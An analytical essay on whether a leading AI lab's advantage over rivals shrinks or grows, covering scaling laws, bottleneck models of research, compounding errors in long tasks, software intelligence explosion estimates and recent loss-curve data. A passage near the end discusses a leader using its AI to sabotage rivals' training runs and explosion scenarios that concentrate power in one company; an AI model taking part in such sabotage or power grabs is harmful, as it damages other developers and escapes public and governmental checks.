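Suppose the leader always has ten times the follower's effective compute, and a model's avoidable error rate is proportional to compute to the power −0.15. The follower's avoidable error rate is then 10^0.15, or about 1.41, times the leader's. Halving the avoidable error rate takes about 100 times the compute.

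If both labs increase their compute 1,000-fold, both error rates fall to 35 percent of what they were.

| | At the start | After both labs grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's error rate | 1.00% | 0.35% |
| Follower's error rate | 1.41% | 0.50% |
| Difference | 0.41 points | 0.15 points |
| Follower's rate divided by leader's | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Leader's advantage in tenfold steps of compute | 1 | 1 |

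The leader still has ten times the follower's compute, but the difference in their error rates has shrunk to about a third of the original 0.41 points. To keep the original difference, the leader would need about 100,000 times the follower's compute. But on a measure that rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, the gap hasn't changed.

Diminishing returns don't shorten the calendar lag either, though on some scales they make it a smaller disadvantage. If both labs' effective compute grows tenfold a year, the follower needs one year to reach the leader's present level, both at the start and at the end.

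### The "meek models" argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the gap closes even if the leader's spending grows exponentially and the follower's never grows. In their scenario, the leader increases its training spending about 3.6-fold a year, while a "meek" developer spends $1,000 on every model. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold for both, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's grows 14-fold.

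They use a standard formula for loss, or prediction error, where C is effective compute:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155.

No amount of compute removes the 1.7, which represents the unpredictability of text itself. Starting both developers at 10^20 operations gives the following results.

| Years after both spent $1,000 | Leader's spending on one model | Gap in loss | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
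| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

The gap peaks after a little over three years. By then, the leader has so little avoidable error left that its extra spending reduces its error by less than better chips and algorithms reduce the meek developer's.

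Measured in time, however, the meek developer falls further and further behind. It moves along the same curve at about half the leader's speed, so after ten years its models are about as good as the leader's were after five. They still predict text almost as well as the leader's current models.

The last row isn't realistic, since $110 trillion is roughly the world economy's annual output. Gundlach and colleagues also consider a leader whose spending stops growing after five years. They find that this hardly affects the gap in loss but does affect the lag, which would rise to about 4.7 years and stay there.

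The evidence supports their argument better for running models than for training them. Gundlach and colleagues found that models on the market costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were rapidly approaching the performance of the best models at any price. When they used model size as a rough guide to training cost, the performance gap seemed to be constant or growing, though they call those data inconclusive. Being able to run models cheaply helps customers more than it helps a rival lab, which has to train a competitive model before it can sell one.

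A small gap in loss may still matter. Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for how much text an ideal statistical test needs to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5 percent risk of error. At the peak gap of 0.20, the test needs about 13 tokens. After twenty years it needs about 220, which is only a long paragraph.

The argument's main limitation is its assumption that models keep learning to predict the same kind of human text. A model that practices on problems and learns from its own results may acquire skills that are rare or absent in that text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their conclusion holds for this kind of training, which has become central to frontier models. They also assume constant rates of progress, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026.

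### Which measures converge?

A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues revised the argument. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that the answer depends on the measure. Let P(C) be a model's score when its developer uses effective compute C. The leader's compute grows by a factor b each year and the follower's by a smaller factor a. They call a measure "meek" if, for any such a and b greater than 1,

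P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) approaches zero as the years t go by.

They call every other measure "mighty". Any measure with a maximum is meek, because both developers eventually get close to it. If a measure has no maximum and its growth is reasonably regular, it is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C).

Very few measures grow that slowly. The logarithm of b^t is t × log b, so a measure that is linear in log C has a gap of t × (log b − log a), which widens every year. For log log C, the gap is constant at log(log b / log a), so a measure has to grow even more slowly than log log C for the gap to close. The gap in log C stayed constant in the earlier example because the leader always had ten times the follower's compute, but here that ratio keeps growing.

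The same ability often has one measure of each kind.

| Ability | Measure on which the gap closes | Measure on which it lasts or grows |
|---|---|---|
| Answering test questions | Percentage correct | Number of nines in the success rate (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) |
| Playing a game with no limit on skill | Share of games won against a fixed opponent | Elo rating |
| Completing long tasks | Chance of finishing a one-hour task | Length of task the model finishes half the time |

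The last pair makes the contrast clearest. Fogelson and colleagues start a leader and a fixed-budget follower at the same level, where each succeeds at a six-minute task in half of its attempts. The leader's task length doubles every seven months, and the follower improves 55 percent as fast. Their assumptions give these figures.

| Years from the start | Task length, leader | Task length, follower | Success on one-hour tasks, leader | Success on one-hour tasks, follower |
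|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 75% | 42% |
| 7 | 400 hours | 9.5 hours | 99.4% | 87% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

A customer who only has one-hour tasks will hardly notice the difference after ten years, but one who wants to hand over an entire project will find the leader's model about 200 times as capable. The seven-month doubling time is out of date. *METR Time Horizons* gives about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, which would halve the time these changes take.

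Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that the general ability behind many benchmarks rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute, which would make it a mighty measure. The frontier hasn't flattened on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a scale of this type.

### What if the leader keeps its efficiency gains secret?

Both papers assume that the follower gets every algorithmic improvement as soon as the leader does. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier company may keep some of its innovations from spreading, which could slow the follower's progress substantially. But they argue that the gap on a meek measure will still close in the long run, as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely.

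The gap between leader and follower could take a very long time to close. In the $1,000 example, the follower halves its avoidable loss every 3.3 years if it receives all of the algorithmic progress. If half of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, stays secret, halving takes 5.3 years. If all of it stays secret and the follower benefits only from better chips, halving takes 13 years. In that case, the gap in loss peaks at 0.55 and is still 0.30 after twenty years, compared with 0.20 and 0.01 when the follower receives all of the progress.

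Secrets that leak after a fixed delay have a much smaller effect, because the follower's algorithms then improve as fast as the leader's and the halving time returns to 3.3 years. Project-specific progress can therefore delay convergence for decades only if the leader's techniques never leak and the follower doesn't discover its own.

### When intelligence isn't what is missing

A large gap in ability between two models may make little difference to what they achieve. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task and how soon. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, which gains little from hiring more of them once it runs out of planes.

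Amodei lists five things that can limit a very intelligent AI:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- a lack of data
- systems that are too chaotic for anyone to predict
- laws, habits and other human constraints
- the laws of physics

Particle physicists, for instance, already have plenty of clever theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. A smarter AI might speed up the building of a larger accelerator, but until the accelerator opened, that AI might do little better than a less intelligent one.

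These limits weaken a leader's advantage wherever they apply. Suppose developing a drug takes 24 months of trials and 12 months of human thinking. A follower whose AI thinks ten times as fast as people would finish in a little over 25 months. A leader whose AI thinks 100 times as fast would finish in a little over 24, about a month sooner.

Amodei still thinks intelligence matters in biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. Better researchers could often have made these discoveries sooner. For example, biologists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He also expects AI to find ways around many limits over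 time, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with better laboratory models.

### Jones's model of research

The economist Benjamin Jones put these ideas into a formula. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a collection of tasks and asks three questions about each field. What share of the tasks can AI do? How productive is it at them? And how badly does a slow task hold up the rest? Progress depends on an average of the output r at each task:

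rate of progress ∝ [average of r^θ]^(1/θ).

The number θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. If θ is 1, the formula is an ordinary average, and very high output at one task can make up for poor output at another. If θ is −1, it is a harmonic mean, in which the weakest tasks count most. For example, if two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one rises to a million, the ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic mean rises only to about 2.

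A laboratory in Jones's model divides its budget between people and machines to get the fastest progress. If machines receive a share s of the budget and become λ times as productive, then with θ at −1

speed-up = (1 − s + s/√λ)^−2.

Machines and other equipment account for about a third of research spending. Even if they became infinitely productive, research would speed up only 2.25-fold. But AI can't replace a telescope or a centrifuge, and if it could do only half of the work that equipment now does, the limit would be 1.44-fold.

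AI can also take over tasks from people, which removes bottlenecks instead of working around them. If AI were infinitely productive, automating a quarter of the human tasks would raise the limit to 4-fold, and automating 90 percent would raise it to 225-fold.

Jones's formula can compare labs, though he doesn't discuss competition between them. In this table, machines already do half of all research tasks. The follower's AI raises productivity on those tasks 10-fold, and the leader's raises it 100-fold.

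| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up with the follower's AI | Speed-up with the leader's AI | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7× | 2.0× | 1.2× |
| Half | 4.1× | 6.8× | 1.6× |
| 90% | 14× | 59× | 4.2× |
| All | 22.5× | 225× | 10× |

While people still do much of the work, a tenfold better AI gives the leader only a small advantage over the follower, but that advantage becomes large as the human bottlenecks disappear. The table also implies that the range of tasks an AI can do may matter more than how well it does them. A lab whose less productive AI automates 90 percent of the human tasks speeds up 14-fold, twice as much as a lab whose more productive AI automates half of them.

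The evidence for strong bottlenecks is reasonable but indirect. An earlier study that Jones coauthored estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a typical value of about −1, but it looked at differences between people on research teams, not between machines. Jones adds that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. His calculations also hold the list of tasks fixed, whereas Amodei expects AI to help researchers replace the slow ones.

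Jones thinks the answer will differ greatly between fields. In pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, a superintelligent AI could speed up progress enormously. In drug development and particle physics, which need many experiments, the gain may be modest.

### Tasks that fail unless every step succeeds

In many kinds of work, small differences in ability add up. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the number of steps a model can complete half the time:

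n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent increases n from 69 steps to 693, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long.

In the first example in this section, the leader starts with an error rate of 1 percent and can complete 69 steps, while the follower starts at 1.41 percent and can complete 49. After both labs grow 1,000-fold, the leader can complete 195 steps and the follower 138. The difference in error rates has shrunk by almost two-thirds, but the difference in task length has nearly tripled.

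Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then repeatedly named a word and asked the model to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. These models became less accurate after making mistakes, so the simple formula overestimated their performance. Reasoning models did not become less accurate in this way.

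GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn, compared with 432 for the next-best model, Claude 4 Sonnet. If their errors were independent, the two models' accuracy on each step would have differed by only about 0.13 percentage points. Those models are now old, but the result shows how two labs' models can score about the same on short questions and very differently on long tasks. This may help explain why open-weight models have trailed further on long simulated cyberattacks than on short hacking exercises.

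Checking makes small errors matter less. If a reviewer finds and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, either lab's model can handle tasks about ten times as long. The leader is still ahead by the same factor, but the follower may now be good enough for most of the work customers have.

### Contests and thresholds

A chess program on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so people who only want to beat human players have no use for a better one. But someone whose opponent is also using a program needs one that is at least slightly better than the opponent's.

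A small edge matters more when a contest has many rounds. A competitor that wins 55 percent of individual rounds wins a 101-round match about 84 percent of the time and a 1,001-round match about 99.9 percent of the time. Financial trading can work this way because a firm places many bets. Cyberattacks can too, since an attacker may need to find only one flaw that the defender missed.

Fogelson and colleagues point out that a winner-takes-all prize, such as a contract for whichever model scores highest, could always go to the leader even if its advantage were tiny. That would require a contest that measures ability very accurately. If luck plays a part and two models are almost equally good, each wins about half the time. Skill may also have a ceiling. In some games, programs approach perfect play and extra computation stops helping.

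A small improvement can also make a new kind of work possible. In January 2026 Willison wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better than earlier models, but had crossed "an invisible capability line" that opened up much harder programming problems. In The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois links the sudden feeling of progress to fewer errors at each step. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes a related effect in planning. A weaker programmer may need twice as many steps and take twice as long on each, so the project takes four times as long.

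A threshold gives the leader an advantage only until the follower crosses it too. If the follower is four months behind, the leader is the only supplier for four months. This can be very profitable, but the leader must reach a new threshold every few months to remain the only supplier.

The same applies to dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. If most of the harm becomes possible at a fixed level of ability, the existence of a better model matters little. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restricting a rival's chips would delay such an ability rather than prevent it.

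### Which uses keep a lead valuable?

Most products combine several of these patterns, but some uses clearly fit one better than another.

| Use | What limits the result | What a better model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Routine questions, summaries and translation | An answer can't be better than correct | Little, once the follower is reliable |
| Large software projects | Errors that accumulate over many steps | A lot, while customers still have longer projects to hand over |
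| Drug development | Trials and laboratory work | Little during trials, but more when choosing what to test |
| Pure mathematics | Almost entirely thinking | A lot until someone publishes the proof |
| Trading and cyberattacks | The opponent's ability | A lot, if the edge is consistent |

Being first can matter even where extra intelligence adds little. A leader that develops a drug only a month sooner may still get the patent. In mathematics, by contrast, rivals can read and use a published proof, although its discoverers keep the credit.

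A use of AI can also move from one pattern to another. Amodei notes that mobile phones began as a technology for the rich, but improved so quickly that paying for a luxury phone soon gave little advantage. The same could happen with AI models for everyday questions. Customers still pay large sums for models that are only months ahead of open models. According to Willison, coding agents became noticeably more useful in November 2025, and companies have since been surprised by how much their staff spend on AI.

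In *Three Observations* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepts that a model's intelligence grows only with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, but describes the value of each equal step in intelligence as "super-exponential". If every tenfold increase in compute adds one step, and every step multiplies the value of the work by ten, then value rises in proportion to compute and there are no diminishing returns to spending, which is close to what OpenAI needs investors to believe. If each step only triples the value, a leader with ten times the follower's compute produces three times as much value.

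Fogelson and colleagues therefore regard revenue as one of the most important measures of AI capability. If customers stop paying more for better models, the leader can't keep increasing its spending faster than its rivals, and its compute advantage will itself begin to shrink.

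## Could automated AI research put a leader out of reach?

Even if a leading lab doesn't sell its best model, it can benefit from using it for AI research. If AI systems do all of that research, each improvement gives the lab better researchers for the next one. Progress that accelerates in this way on a fixed stock of chips is called a software intelligence explosion. Amodei has argued that self-improving AI could turn a temporary American lead over China into a durable one.

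### When does progress speed itself up?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the feedback loop with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder the next doubling is.

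- If it takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress fades.
- If it takes only three papers, the two AIs need a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, the doublings keep getting faster, and by the eighth month the equations give infinite progress.

New ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates in the second because the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

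The returns to research effort, r, measure this balance as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. If r is 1, they all take the same time, and if r is 3, each takes 37 percent less time than the last.

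### Where the estimates of r come from

Researchers can estimate r before AI research is automated, using data from the decades in which humans have improved software. Epoch AI compared growth in the number of researchers with efficiency gains in several fields. Its central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought estimated r for current AI at about 1 to 4, then lowered this to 0.5 to 2 for a scenario in which the chip supply stops growing.

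In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) started from the image-recognition figure and adjusted it in five steps.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4.0 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3.0 |
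| Researchers can't look for methods that need ever larger runs | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

The range around the final estimate of r is 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a probability of about 60 percent that r is above 1.

Without the two upward adjustments, the same downward steps would reduce r to about 0.4, and progress would fade quickly. Some upward adjustment is clearly right, since the original figure leaves out most of what makes one model a better researcher than another, but its size is partly guesswork. Davidson and Houlden chose a multiplier of 2 for the first adjustment, based on estimates of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity.

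### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden imagine a lab that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. The lab then has 900 times as much research labor but no more chips for experiments. A simple economic model suggests that its software would improve about 15 times as fast as before, and estimates based on surveys of AI researchers range from 10 to 28 times. To be conservative, Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

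They conclude that the lab would probably (about 60 percent) make more than three years of AI progress in less than a year. Three years separated GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They put the chance of more than ten years of progress in less than a year at about 20 percent.

Most of this result comes from the initial jump in speed, not from the feedback loop. Software has supplied about half of recent progress, so fitting three years of overall progress into one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. In the range Davidson and Houlden use, the initial jump has a 60 percent chance of being more than sixfold. They also assume that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. With their median values, each software doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the last,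 and progress starts to slow again after software has improved by a few factors of ten.

A follower could still fall a long way behind, even if r is exactly 1. If the leader automates its research six months before the follower and immediately goes eight times as fast, it makes four years of ordinary software progress in those six months.

### Will ideas or experiments run out?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. One of his main examples is the computer chip. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but the research effort behind each doubling rose 18-fold.

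This evidence gives an r of about 5, well above 1. The 18-fold increase in effort is about four doublings, and the number of transistors doubled more than 21 times in the same period. The result is close to the estimates of 5 to 7 that Forethought cites for computing hardware. If chips could have designed their successors without help, progress would have accelerated despite the growing difficulty.

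Thorstad's argument is stronger as a warning about the future. In most fields, returns to research diminish faster than they have in software, and software may come to resemble those fields once researchers have found the easier improvements. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by lowering r every time software improves, but nobody knows how fast r will fall.

A shortage of computing power for experiments could also stop the acceleration. In Davidson and Houlden's model, extra labor can make up for scarce chips without limit, although with diminishing returns. If labor and chips instead combine through a harmonic mean, as in Jones's model of research, and have equal weights, even unlimited labor could at most double the total research input. The initial jump would then be at most twofold, and later improvements in AI researchers would add almost nothing.

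Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If an efficiency gain halves the computation needed to train a model of a given size, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Researchers can also learn from small tests. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. This reply is weaker for methods that help only in large training runs, since small experiments may not reveal them, however many are run.

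Recent evidence is mixed. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's newly published figures. Better methods have evidently replaced a lot of computation in the final training run. But Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

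Training a new frontier model also takes about three months, and a lab can't use the model as a researcher until it is trained. Forethought suggests splitting efficiency gains between better models and shorter training runs. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make a run three times shorter and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. This would let progress keep accelerating, but more slowly than if the lab could use each improvement immediately.

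### A race with a six-month lag

Suppose r is high enough for each doubling of software efficiency to take 20 percent less time than the last. In the simplest model, that means an r of about 1.5. The leader's first doubling takes 6 months, the second 4.8 and the third 3.84. The time it needs for n doublings is

months = 30 × (1 − 0.8^n).

The follower has the same chips and makes the same discoveries, but starts six months later. The last column uses a lower r of about 0.8, at which each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before.

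| Month | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Gap in doublings | Leader's efficiency relative to follower's | Gap if doublings slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2× | 1.0 |
| 12 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.4× | 0.8 |
| 18 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 3.5× | 0.7 |
| 24 | 7.2 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 8.6× | 0.6 |
| 29 | 15.2 | 6.5 | 8.7 | 420× | 0.6 |

Both projects follow the same path, so the follower stays six months behind throughout. But the leader goes from having twice the follower's efficiency to having 420 times as much, because efficiency doubles more and more times in six months. When r is below 1, the same lag gives the leader a shrinking efficiency advantage.

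The faster progress is, the more a pause reduces the leader's lead. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and safety. If the leader in this race stopped for six weeks at month 24, the follower would be four and a half months behind instead of six. At month 29, the gap would be 4.6 doublings instead of 8.7.

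The race also assumes that the follower can't go faster than the leader. Suppose the follower has enough extra chips to complete each doubling in three-quarters of the leader's time. On Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, that would take roughly 50 percent more chips than the leader has. Despite starting six months late, the follower then draws level at month 24 and pulls ahead. In an accelerating race, a modest advantage in chips can matter more than a head start, which is encouraging for a company like Google.

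### What happens when software stops improving

Under the formula, the leader's software becomes infinitely efficient at month 30, but there must be some limit to what a given stock of chips can do. Suppose software efficiency can double only 15 times, an improvement of about 33,000-fold. The leader reaches that limit just before month 29, and then the follower starts to close the gap.

| Months after the leader reaches the limit | Gap in doublings | Leader's efficiency relative to follower's |
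|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 365× |
| 2 | 7.0 | 130× |
| 4 | 4.8 | 27× |
| 5 | 3.0 | 8× |
| 6 | None | Equal |

The follower reaches the limit exactly six months after the leader, without copying anything. It does most of its catching up near the end, so the leader's advantage stays above a hundredfold for about two months.

The size of the gap depends on how much software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden guess that it could improve by between a million-fold and 10^16-fold after full automation. They base this partly on the human brain, which learns with perhaps a ten-thousandth of the computation they expect the first automated AI researcher to need. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two skeptics they cite, doubt that an explosion would continue past a tenfold improvement. With a tenfold limit, the leader in this race would never have more than about three times the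 follower's efficiency.

A distant limit doesn't guarantee an enormous gap either. If software could double 40 times, the formula implies that the leader would complete the last ten doublings in about a day. That is impossible if each doubling requires a new training run. If every doubling takes at least a month, a follower six months behind can never be more than six doublings behind.

Software progress is also likely to slow gradually rather than stop suddenly. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. The leader therefore slows down first, and the follower starts to close the efficiency gap before the leader reaches the limit.

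### Making a temporary lead permanent

To escape for good, the leader must use its temporary software advantage to gain something the follower can't get by continuing its own research, most obviously chips. Suppose each lab has 100 units of computing power and suppliers deliver another 200 during the six months. If the labs split the new chips equally, each finishes with 200 units. If the leader buys them all, it finishes with 300 units to the follower's 100, and the follower can no longer close the gap through better software alone.

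Even that advantage would shrink if the follower could buy chips made later. If the two labs split the next 400 units equally, the leader would have 500 units to the follower's 300. So the leader would have to keep outbidding the follower, perhaps with income from products that nobody else could offer. It couldn't produce a large supply of its own in time, because a new chip factory takes years to build. Its rivals also have contracts with the same suppliers, and those suppliers have good reason not to depend on a single customer.

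The leader could instead try to stop its rivals. It might persuade its government to cut off their chip supply or forbid them to train more powerful models, or it might use its AI to sabotage their training runs. Government restrictions need political support and sabotage is illegal in most places, so a company would probably need a state behind it to succeed at either. A government could also use the interval to take control of the leading project.

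Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why the ways a leader could escape catch-up depend on which parts of AI development feed back into further AI progress. AI could improve only software, it could also design better chips, or robots could also build the chip factories.

| Type of explosion | Slowest step | Rough chance that progress accelerates | Who would share control |
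|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Training new models, which takes months | 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms |
| Software and chip design | Making new chips, which takes many months | 75% | Also chip companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Full-stack, with automated chip production | Building factories, which takes years | 90% | Also mining, construction and energy companies in many countries |

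These chances leave aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

A company that already has enough chips could go through a software explosion with little help from others. Forethought therefore expects a software explosion to concentrate power the most, possibly in a single company. In a full-stack explosion, the leader would need thousands of suppliers, who could demand a share of the gains or supply its rivals too. It would also be slower, giving governments and competitors more time to respond.

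The explosion most favorable to a single leader is thus the one least likely to accelerate. It may also be only the first stage. In Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then slows, and the next burst of progress must wait for better chips and new factories. A leader that had not secured those chips and factories by the end of the first stage would enter the next with close rivals.

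### Using the leader's model to build the next one

Parker Whitfill, who studies the economics of AI research, has questioned whether self-improvement favors the leader. If OpenAI used GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, a follower could then pay for access to GPT-8 and use it to build GPT-9. The follower would not have paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8, so OpenAI's earlier work might not keep it ahead.

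One answer is that OpenAI could also use GPT-8, and could start sooner. Access to the same AI researcher would bring the follower closer, but to overtake OpenAI it would need an advantage such as better ideas or more chips. It might buy the chips with the money it saved by not developing the earlier models, which is the strongest part of Whitfill's objection.

The leader can also keep its best models in-house and sell only weaker ones, or sell the best models' output without giving customers access to the models themselves. It can limit how much each customer uses a model, which would hinder rivals if useful research takes an enormous amount of computing. Stopping rivals from using a model for AI research would be harder, because such work looks much like ordinary programming.

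Suppose the leader in the race above sells each model three months after building it. At month 24, the follower's own software has doubled 4.1 times, but it can buy the leader's model from month 21, when the leader's software had doubled 5.4 times. If the follower can pay for them, its AI researchers become about 2.4 times as productive, but they are still less than a third as productive as the leader's. A shorter delay would help the follower more, and stealing the newest model would remove the delay.

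Anthropic's figures show that a leading lab uses better models than it sells. 机器之心 reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, scores 179.4 on its internal version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, while unreleased models from September and November score 181.8 and 186.3. A rival that bought access to the best Claude in November therefore got a weaker model than Anthropic's staff had two months earlier. This gives the leader a real but still short head start.

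### OpenAI's sudden improvement

If a feedback loop were beginning, one lab's progress might speed up sharply, as the decline in OpenAI's pretraining loss has. Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. Cotra and Denain estimate that, leaving out the unreleased model, the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

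Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. At the new pace, OpenAI's loss would fall from GPT-6.2 Astra's level to 0.70 in about five months, compared with almost three years at the old pace.

However, the acceleration may have a more ordinary cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI applied a backlog of human ideas and unused computing power in a few months. This explanation fits the timing well, and it implies that the rapid improvement will end when the backlog runs out, whereas a feedback loop would keep it going.

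### Did OpenAI pull away from its rivals?

OpenAI was already at or near the front when the acceleration began. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's models set three records in a row on the Capabilities Index between December 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI was also first on Artificial Analysis's index in January. By November, after nine months of much faster improvement in pretraining, it had fallen to second on that index, behind Anthropic.

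The results are similar on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, where GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, between the Claude models that Anthropic released in August and September. The comparison slightly favors Anthropic, which tested its own models with the best internal settings and OpenAI's with the public ones. Even so, nothing suggests that OpenAI's public models are out of rivals' reach.

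OpenAI's rivals may have accelerated too. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's loss as falling much more steeply in 2026, but the figures only partly support this. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year between March 2023 and April 2026, and its released models continued at about 0.022 a year from then until November. Only its unreleased models make the recent decline look clearly faster, at about 0.036 to 0.046 a year. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic and OpenAI use different data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. The shapes show a far greater acceleration at OpenAI.

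A better explanation is that pretraining loss leaves out the later stages of training, which have supplied much of OpenAI's progress. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on the capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 137. A rival with a worse base model can therefore match the leader if the rival is better at the later stages of training.

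Capability gains haven't sped up along with the improvement in OpenAI's loss. Anthropic's released models gained about 22 points a year on its index from February 2025 to June 2026, and about 23 a year from then to November. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's suggested explanation for the mismatch, which is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs. METR presents this as a hypothesis that it has checked less than its usual reports.

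Anthropic's unreleased models improved faster, gaining 10.5 points between August and November, a pace of about 42 points a year. Three models over three months are too few to establish a trend, but the fastest progress would appear first in models that only the lab can use.

### What OpenAI's own code can reveal

Cotra and Denain's analysis covers 13 models, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. A fixed sample works well for tracking one company's progress because other developers can't train on it to improve their scores. It is much less informative about the rest of the field, since a model could get better at predicting OpenAI's programming style without improving equally at medicine or law, and nobody has published results for Google's or Anthropic's models on the same code.

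The measurements may also have flaws. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. Thezvi mentions a concern that the scores may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact, but Thezvi doubts this. The change in tokens came with GPT-4o, long before 2026, so it can't easily explain the recent break. Newer models might have trained on later versions of the same programs, which would make the test easier even if OpenAI excluded the test files.

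Even perfect measurements of loss wouldn't be enough to estimate r, because researchers also need to know how much research input produced the improvement, and OpenAI has published only the improvement. OpenAI was also adding chips throughout, whereas a software explosion is progress on a fixed stock of chips. If human researchers, AI assistants and larger training runs all contributed, the same curve could fit an r above or below 1.

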